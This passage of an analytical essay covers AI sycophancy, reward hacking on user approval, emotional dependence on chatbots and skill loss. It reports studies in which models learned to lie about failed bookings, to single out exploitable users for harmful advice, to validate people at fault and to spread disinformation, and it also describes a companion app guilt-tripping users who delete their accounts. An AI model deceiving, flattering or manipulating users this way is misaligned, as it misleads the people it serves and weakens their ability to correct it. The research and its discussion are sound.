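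Severe cases were rare, at about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations in one week's sample (0.076 per cent), but the paper estimates that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

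Claude emphatically agreed with suspicions people already had, for instance that relatives and colleagues were spying on them, and they came back with bigger ones. It rarely made up a false story itself. Some people cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships as a result, and most of them still believed the story when the conversation ended. Other people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and regretted it at once because the message didn't sound like them. In the value-judgement cases, people asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a boyfriend was abusive, and Claude gave a verdict without asking what they thought was acceptable.

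Users rated a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average where people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. The rated set included some cases of people making such judgements, although the December sample had none. Approval was probably lower for these two distortions because their signs often include regret, whereas people who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it. Ratings can therefore miss harm that people don't notice, which was also the flaw in Alice's satisfaction survey.

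However, the study measured the potential for harm, not harm itself. A woman who asks Claude whether her boyfriend's behaviour is abusive may get a sound answer, check it with two friends and leave him for good reasons. The study analysed each conversation separately, so it would miss her talks with friends, or her regret a week later over a message she sent, if she never mentioned it. It therefore probably missed some harm and flagged some conversations that caused none. It also had no comparison group. Some people who believed in a plot by December might have come to believe in it anyway, for example after talking to a sympathetic relative.

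One weakness of the ratings is that a model from the company under examination produced them. When the researchers compared its ratings with people's, more than 95 per cent were within one level. That is a generous test on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise. Conversations with potential for distortion became more common in the rated set during 2025, but the people who gave ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

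### Learning to please

If people approve of conversations that mislead them, training a system on their approval could make it mislead them more. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to earn approval from users simulated by other models. It learned to tell users that a failed flight booking had succeeded, and to encourage users who were tempted by drugs or violence and seemed likely to reward it for doing so.

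It did this even when only 2 per cent of users would reward bad advice. Sensible advice gets good ratings from the rest, so to please everyone the model had to identify the 2 per cent and treat them differently. Hints in their descriptions, such as being easily convinced, were enough. Most users would never see anything wrong, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly missed the behaviour. The remedies were unreliable. When the researchers removed conversations that a second model judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of their trips.

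Later work suggests that the harm needn't be confined to a minority. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) also trained a model with simulated users. Some of these users wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model had no information about which ones. They then tested it on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Before training, it told about 34 per cent of the people at fault that they weren't in the wrong. That figure rose by 3 or 4 percentage points for every extra 10 per cent of training users who wanted validation, so it would reach roughly 50 per cent if half of them did.

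The trained model could tell people at fault from the rest as well as before, but it sided more readily with both groups. Asking it to be honest made almost no difference. When the simulated users stated what they wanted during training, the model went back to treating them differently according to what they wanted. It sided with nearly everyone who wanted validation, whatever they had done, and became stricter with the others. Which of these happens in practice may depend on how much an assistant knows about its users, and many assistants now remember earlier conversations.

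Companies have met a milder version of the problem with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people, and blamed this partly on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how flaws in people's ratings can teach a model to put agreement before accuracy. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on the development of chatbots in public use, reports that predictions of users' thumbs up were unsuitable for training a model directly. People tend to press the button at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so the model could learn to flatter. The developers still use these predictions to help rank possible answers.

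*Who's in Charge?* found that Anthropic's training signal did somewhat better. The researchers used 360 invented prompts that tempted Claude to take over someone's judgement, and had a model of the kind that scores answers during training pick the best of up to 32 replies. Its choices didn't change such behaviour by much, so the signal didn't strongly reward taking over people's judgement, but didn't discourage it either.

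Competition may add to the pressure on AI systems to mislead people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the election setting, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. If real audiences respond in the same way, having several governing systems compete for public support could make each of them less honest. But real audiences may well respond differently, because real voters, unlike simulated ones, can get tired of a candidate or hear from other people that he lied.

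### Longer exposure and real authority

We can't infer the effect of years of exposure from these findings. Suppose one conversation leaves someone 1.9 points closer to a position ten months later, and she has ten such conversations over several years. She ends up 19 points closer if each conversation adds its own 1.9 points, but only 1.9 points closer if each one just restores what had faded since the last. The follow-up data fit both possibilities, as well as a third in which she loses interest and stops listening. Research on emotional attachment to chatbots and on lost skills covers longer periods, but it measures different outcomes.

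Researchers running a longer trial would have trouble finding a comparison group. They could ask a thousand people to avoid AI systems for five years, but these people would still read emails written with AI help and argue with friends who use AI. It would be better to compare whole regions, as Cantoni and colleagues did when China introduced its textbooks province by province. But AI assistants reached most countries almost at once, so researchers have largely lost the chance to do this.

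Questionnaires can also fail over long periods because people may start to use the words differently. A man might rate the importance of independence as 6 out of 7 today and again in ten years, when he calls himself independent even though an assistant chooses his jobs and friends. Only someone who looked at how he lived would notice the difference.

The trials are even weaker evidence about a system that governs. Their participants could end the chat and go back to their newspapers and families, and the chatbot couldn't affect their wages, their children's school or what their friends heard. A governing system could influence all of these for decades, and the people who designed the questionnaires would live under it too. That might make it far more persuasive than a chatbot in a paid survey, but it might also give people more reason to suspect its motives and make them warier.

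## Dependence and the ability to judge, refuse and leave

Citizens who were wary of a governing system could correct it only if they could also tell when it was wrong, bring themselves to refuse it, and manage without it for at least a while. Long reliance could weaken any of these abilities, even if the system never changed anyone's opinions.

A lot of reliance doesn't have this effect. A woman with type 1 diabetes depends on insulin to stay alive, but she can still notice a bad batch, complain to the manufacturer or change brands. An accountant who uses a calculator may be slower at long division than his grandfather was, but this harms no one.

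A driver who can't cross her own city without an app has lost the skill she would need to notice when its directions are wrong. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may have lost no skill, but he might put up with a lot of bad treatment to keep the chatbot. In a town where the clinic, the bank and the school deal only with people's AI assistants, a resident could be fully competent, feel nothing for her assistant and still have no workable way to give it up. Learning to navigate again would help the driver, but retraining wouldn't help the widower or the resident.

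### Which skills are worth keeping

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would ruin people's memories. The king had a point, since few people today can recite an epic poem, but hardly anyone would give up books to get that ability back.

A lost skill matters more when people need it to check whatever replaced it. Suppose that each year a caseworker reviews 1,000 decisions that software has made about benefit claims. The numbers in the table are invented.

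| | Wrong decisions by the software | Share she catches | Wrong decisions that reach claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 75% | 5 |
| Sixth year | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Sixth year, after a faulty update | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| The same update, if she had kept her skill | 100 | 75% | 25 |

By the sixth year the software has improved, and she is out of practice because she rarely finds anything wrong. Her office sees the same five mistakes as before and has no reason to worry. Her loss of skill shows only when an update goes wrong, and then twice as many people get a wrong decision as would have if she had stayed in practice. Airlines make pilots rehearse rare failures in simulators for much the same reason.

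Experiments that give people AI help and then remove it suggest that such losses can happen. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 on nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students who practised mathematics with or without a chatbot. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided the harm. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, and those who worked alone averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill they would most need to supervise an AI system's code.

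Those students and programmers failed to gain a skill, but experts may also lose one they already have. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found growths that can become cancerous fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent after it. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

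### Practising moral judgement

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended this worry to morality in a 2015 paper on what she called moral deskilling. She starts from Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things. A nurse deciding how much to tell a frightened patient needs skill as well as good intentions. She has to notice what he is really asking, judge what he can bear, and learn from her mistakes. If a machine takes over these conversations, she may gradually lose the ability to have them, even if she stays as kind as ever. Vallor's own examples include weapons that take over soldiers' decisions and robots that care for the old and sick. She also thought technology could improve moral skills if people designed it to.

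Moral judgement is harder to test than mathematics because no exam has an agreed answer key. Nobody knows how quickly it fades, or whether practising it at home preserves it at work. People have taken moral advice from priests, rabbis and grandmothers for thousands of years without obviously becoming helpless. The people in *Who's in Charge?* who asked Claude whether they had behaved badly may have wanted only a second opinion, and one such question does no harm. Someone who had settled every quarrel by asking Claude since the age of twelve would be a better test of Vallor's claim.

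Moral judgement is among the last skills that people governed by an AI system should give up, even if they are worse at it than the system. It may be fine for people to lose the skill of driving once a machine drives better, because crashes would show if the machine got worse. If the system's moral judgement got worse, there would be no crash to show it, and people would have to recognise the mistake using the judgement they had stopped practising.

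### A machine nobody can mend

In Forster's *The Machine Stops*, the Machine collapses slowly, and people complain as it happens. Vashti, who lectures on music from her underground room, hears a gasping noise in the pieces she loves. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix it. The noise continues, and people eventually stop minding it. The artificial fruit goes mouldy, the bath water begins to smell, and one day the beds fail to appear. The Committee then admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair.

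Vashti's judgement is good enough at first. She hears the noise and objects to it, but her complaint fails because nobody can act on it. Each engineer has learned one part of the Machine, and those who understood all of it died long ago. As people get used to each defect, they also lose the ability to notice how much the Machine has deteriorated.

Something mildly similar happened in April 2020, when a surge in unemployment claims overwhelmed New Jersey's decades-old computers. The governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Some people still knew it, and scarcity tends to raise the pay for such skills, which encourages others to learn them. This fails only if nobody is left to teach the skills and nobody can work out the old system from its records. Both are true in Forster's story, which makes it an extreme case, but it is still some reason to keep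 people who can run essential services without the system, even when they look like a waste of money.

### Safe from everything

The robots in Williamson's *With Folded Hands* never break down. They won't let Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, drive or shave himself. They won't let his wife cook, because knives and stoves are dangerous. The doors of their rebuilt house have no handles a human can work. His daughter wanted to be a great violinist, but gives up because the robots already play perfectly.

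The daughter's despair is the least convincing part as a forecast. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and chess is as popular as ever. People don't usually need to be the best at something to enjoy it. The bans do more lasting damage. Nobody can learn to cook without holding a knife, and people who never take small risks can't learn which risks are worth taking.

The inventor told the robots to guard people from harm without mentioning happiness, but that omission doesn't seem to be his mistake, because the robots treat unhappiness as a harm and cure it with brain surgery. After Underhill sees what they have done to the inventor, he hurriedly assures a robot that he is perfectly happy. He can still tell that something is terribly wrong, but saying so would only get him an operation. A system that responds to complaints by treating the person who complains can't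 learn from the complaints, and people who realise this will stop complaining to avoid being treated.

### Advice that is always better

In Scott Alexander's short story *The Whispering Earring* (2012), a jewel advises whoever wears it. It first whispers that the wearer would be better off taking it off, and if she keeps it on, it never repeats that suggestion. It then advises her on important decisions, and later on what to eat for breakfast and when to go to bed. Eventually it directs her muscle movements in its own language, which she has learned to follow without thinking. Its advice isn't always the best possible, but it is always better than what she would have come up with on her own. Wearers become rich and well loved, and none has ever regretted following its advice. When they die, the priests who prepare their bodies find that the parts of the brain used for thinking have wasted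 away and the parts that control reflexes have grown.

The wearer has a good defence, even though most readers take this as a horror story. Nobody forced or tricked her, and the earring warned her against itself before she had lost anything, which neither CelestAI nor Allocator did. It doesn't push someone else's idea of success on her. If she would be happiest doing a careless job and going back to bed, it suggests that. We don't pity a woman who follows an excellent doctor's advice, or think she would be freer if she ignored it and became ill. The wearer's brain has wasted away, but a man who drives everywhere has weak legs, and we don't usually say that his car has killed him. A defender could even argue that the earring must contain a detailed model of her wishes to advise her so well. Perhaps her thinking has moved from her head into the earring, in which case she has lost no more than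 an upload loses.

The earring first whispers that the wearer would be better off without it, which is awkward for this defence. If its advice is always better than her own judgement, that advice was too, and she did worse by keeping the earring on. Pointing to its other merits doesn't solve the problem, because they depend on the same record of being right.

The lack of regret is weak evidence too, since to feel regret a wearer must compare her life with the one she might have had. Someone who could have made that comparison at twenty may be unable to at fifty, when the earring is moving her tongue. Unlike Underhill, who hides his complaints, she may by then be unable to form any.

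The promise that the earring's advice will be better than her own judgement also becomes easier to keep as she declines. If decisions could be scored out of 100, and she would have scored 60 by herself when she first put the earring on, its advice had to score above 60. Once her own judgement has dropped to 10, advice that scores 15 would still keep the promise, even though it is far worse than what she would once have decided alone. The earring in the story seems to go on giving good advice, but the promise doesn't guarantee that. An AI adviser could likewise get worse and still outperform its users if they got worse faster. To detect this, its developers would need to compare it with people who hadn't been relying on it.

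One reply is that she has moved into the earring. Whether that is true depends on whether the earring thinks as she did or only predicts what will please her, which is unclear from the story. Either way, other people have lost someone they could argue with.

In the story, an investigator who has read the records puts the earring on, questions it for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it away. He can do this because he comes from outside, knows what to look for and doesn't yet depend on the earring.

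### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Researchers have studied attachment more closely than any other kind of dependence on present systems. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. By the end, people were slightly less lonely on average but spent less time with others. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain both changes.

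People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. But they chose how long to talk, averaging about five minutes a day, with a maximum of nearly 28. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and talked more for that reason. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are stronger evidence. After allowing for time spent, people assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those with free topics but, surprisingly, less emotionally dependent. Among the heaviest users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. Telling people to keep to practical matters may therefore not protect them.

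In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly varied how strongly an AI system encouraged people to befriend it. They adjusted the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to extremely friendly. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation.

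At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. People with friendly versions felt about 6 points sadder when their conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health was no better. Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking something from wanting it, as addiction research does. In their trial, 23 per cent of people came to want their AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one. The figure falls to one in every 11 if the friendly version also discussed personal matters and the cold one discussed politics.

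The most attractive version was moderately friendly, at half the strongest setting. The typical model released in 2025 was at a little over a quarter, so developers who made their models somewhat friendlier would move towards the level that produced the most attachment. But the trial measured "wanting" by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and this sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. People can be sad to lose something they enjoy without being dependent on it, and the trial didn't test whether anyone tried to stop and couldn't.

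The two trials seem to conflict on personal conversations, which Kirk and colleagues found raised reliance by nearly 9 points compared with political ones. But their measure of reliance included acting on the AI's advice, whereas Fang and colleagues asked about distress and feelings of need. The two trials also used different comparison topics. Talking about private matters might make people readier to follow a chatbot's advice without making them feel that they need it. For a governing system, that readiness would matter more than loneliness does.

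### Confiding in a companion

Trials that give people a chatbot for a month may miss those who have already chosen one as a friend. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Only 11.8 per cent said they used it mainly for companionship, but 51 per cent used words like "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot.

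People who used a chatbot mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, especially if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot. Those with few close friends and relatives were more likely to use it this way, and there was no sign that it made up for the lack. The additional link with confiding was clear when Zhang and colleagues grouped users by their stated main reason for using a chatbot, but not when they grouped them by how they described the relationship. Because this was a survey, unhappiness may have led people to confide in chatbots rather than the other way round. Intensive use in general went with higher well-being, so the finding doesn't support a general warning against chatbots.

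Confiding in a friend usually goes with feeling better. One possible reason for the difference is that a chatbot can't share anything about itself in return (Stanford University, 2026). Another is that a friend who keeps hearing the same complaint will eventually suggest doing something about it.

In Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School says that talking to a caring chatbot makes people less lonely for a while, and helps the loneliest most, but that they start the next day as lonely as before. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain, replies that this suggests an addictive technology. But needing something every day doesn't make it an addiction, since people also need to eat every day. Evidence that the chatbot keeps people from something better would count against it. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen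 distress over time* describes research, based on two years of Reddit posts and on interviews, that suggests this happens, though people who post about their AI companions aren't typical.

Stronger claims about attachment or addiction go beyond this evidence. Research still needs clearer definitions, questionnaires designed for AI, and more experiments and long-term studies. Psychologists usually require more than fondness to call something attachment, such as turning to a particular figure for safety when frightened. Addiction usually involves failing to stop despite serious harm. A person can score highly on a questionnaire about missing a chatbot without meeting either standard. The evidence indicates that some people grow fond of chatbots, miss them and want more of them, and that a few may be in real trouble, but it doesn't yet show that ordinary use takes away people's ability to stop.

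### When the company changes the companion

Some of the best evidence about losing a chatbot comes from cases where companies changed theirs. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that De Freitas and colleagues studied 54,861 Reddit posts from the month before and the month after each of two updates. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after an Italian regulator raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which users found colder and less flattering.

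| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users wrote on forums that their AI companion was gone or had become someone else. The researchers classified words and didn't diagnose anyone. People who post on these forums are also probably more attached than most users. De Freitas doesn't think attachment to an AI is bad in itself, since it can make people feel secure, but he worries that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next. On Pettit's view, a company with that power dominates its users even if it never makes another update.

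These users could still object, and they protested so loudly that OpenAI soon gave paying customers the old model back. The Decoder describes a study of 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model. About 27 per cent of the posts showed emotional attachment, but according to the study, users protested mainly because they were forced to switch. That is a reasonable complaint, and people make it about ordinary software too.

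But they were objecting to a change that made the system less flattering, which many people would call a correction. Attachment can leave people able to protest but turn their protests against anyone who tries to repair the system. If a fault made a governing system comforting and slightly dishonest, a million citizens might campaign against fixing it, and politicians who wanted their votes would listen.

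Companies can also make it harder for people to leave. Neuroscience News reports that Character.AI showed people who were deleting their accounts a message saying they would lose "the love we shared". *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that no major companion service had designed a proper ending for these relationships, even though users of the app Soulmate held digital funerals when it closed. A notice period, a copy of the conversations and a gradual farewell would cost companies little. They would also make it easier to correct or withdraw a system, because fewer people would feel that the engineers were taking away a friend overnight.

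### Two rules for acceptable reliance

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), published by Anthropic in January 2026, sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. It asks Claude not to encourage reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would "endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can then supply it. If they have said they want to become a better programmer, Claude should take that into account. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support.

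People already rely on doctors and encyclopedias they can't check. In a section on "epistemic autonomy", people's ability to think and form beliefs for themselves, Askell and Carlsmith say that relying on an AI system can be just as healthy if the system is reliable and people would trust it less if it stopped being reliable. The caseworker in the sixth year doesn't meet this condition, because although her trust had grown with the software's record, she was slow to notice when the record changed.

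Joe Carlsmith, who wrote parts of this document, is a philosopher who has doubted that a person has only one ideal self. His doubts apply here because someone who has used Claude for ten years may reflect with habits that Claude helped to form. It would be safer to ask what she would have endorsed before she started using Claude, or to ask her again after a month without it.

Anthropic says it will report where Claude's behaviour departs from these intentions, for example in the documents it publishes with new models. Outsiders could test some of this themselves. For example, they could tell Claude they want to learn statistics, ask it for answers, and see whether it teaches them anything. To test whether trust follows reliability, researchers could give paid volunteers an assistant that gradually becomes less accurate on one subject and measure how soon they stop believing it. But the document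 that sets out these intentions doesn't say how much unhealthy reliance would be too much, and Anthropic decides what to do about the results.

China has had binding rules on human-like AI services since 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally. Under the draft, providers could not design these services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce addiction. They would have to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were, and step in when someone showed extreme distress or addiction. They would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily without using the conversation to keep them there.

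An inspector could check the reminder with a phone and a clock, and test the exit by trying to quit, which would catch a message like Character.AI's. Rules like these are crude. A man who talks to his companion for 110 minutes every night would never see the reminder, while a novelist trying out dialogue on a companion might see it twice a day. But a company can't easily dispute whether it followed them. The duty to assess dependence is much harder to check, and it requires the provider to monitor people's feelings closely. A company or state with that information would know who found it hardest to leave.

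The draft focuses on emotional services, so it also misses most cases in which people lose skills. A programmer who can no longer find errors without an assistant, or an official who always accepts the software's score, may have no feelings about the tool. Anthropic's document covers the programmer, at least if she has said that she wants to improve, but she has no way to enforce it. Combining the approaches would help. A law could require companies to provide a clear way to leave, give notice of major changes, and publish what happens to people's skills and well-being over several years. The assistant would still judge whether a particular person wants an answer or a lesson.

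Neither document requires anyone to find out whether people can still manage without the system. Hospitals test their emergency generators by running on them for a while, because a generator that nobody has started for five years may not start. A benefits office could have its caseworkers decide a random sample of claims each year without seeing the software's answer, and compare the results with earlier years. A town could run its clinic and school admissions by hand for a week. These tests would be expensive and annoying, and claimants might have to wait longer. But if the caseworkers' results got worse, the office would know what they needed to practise while it still employed someone who could teach them.
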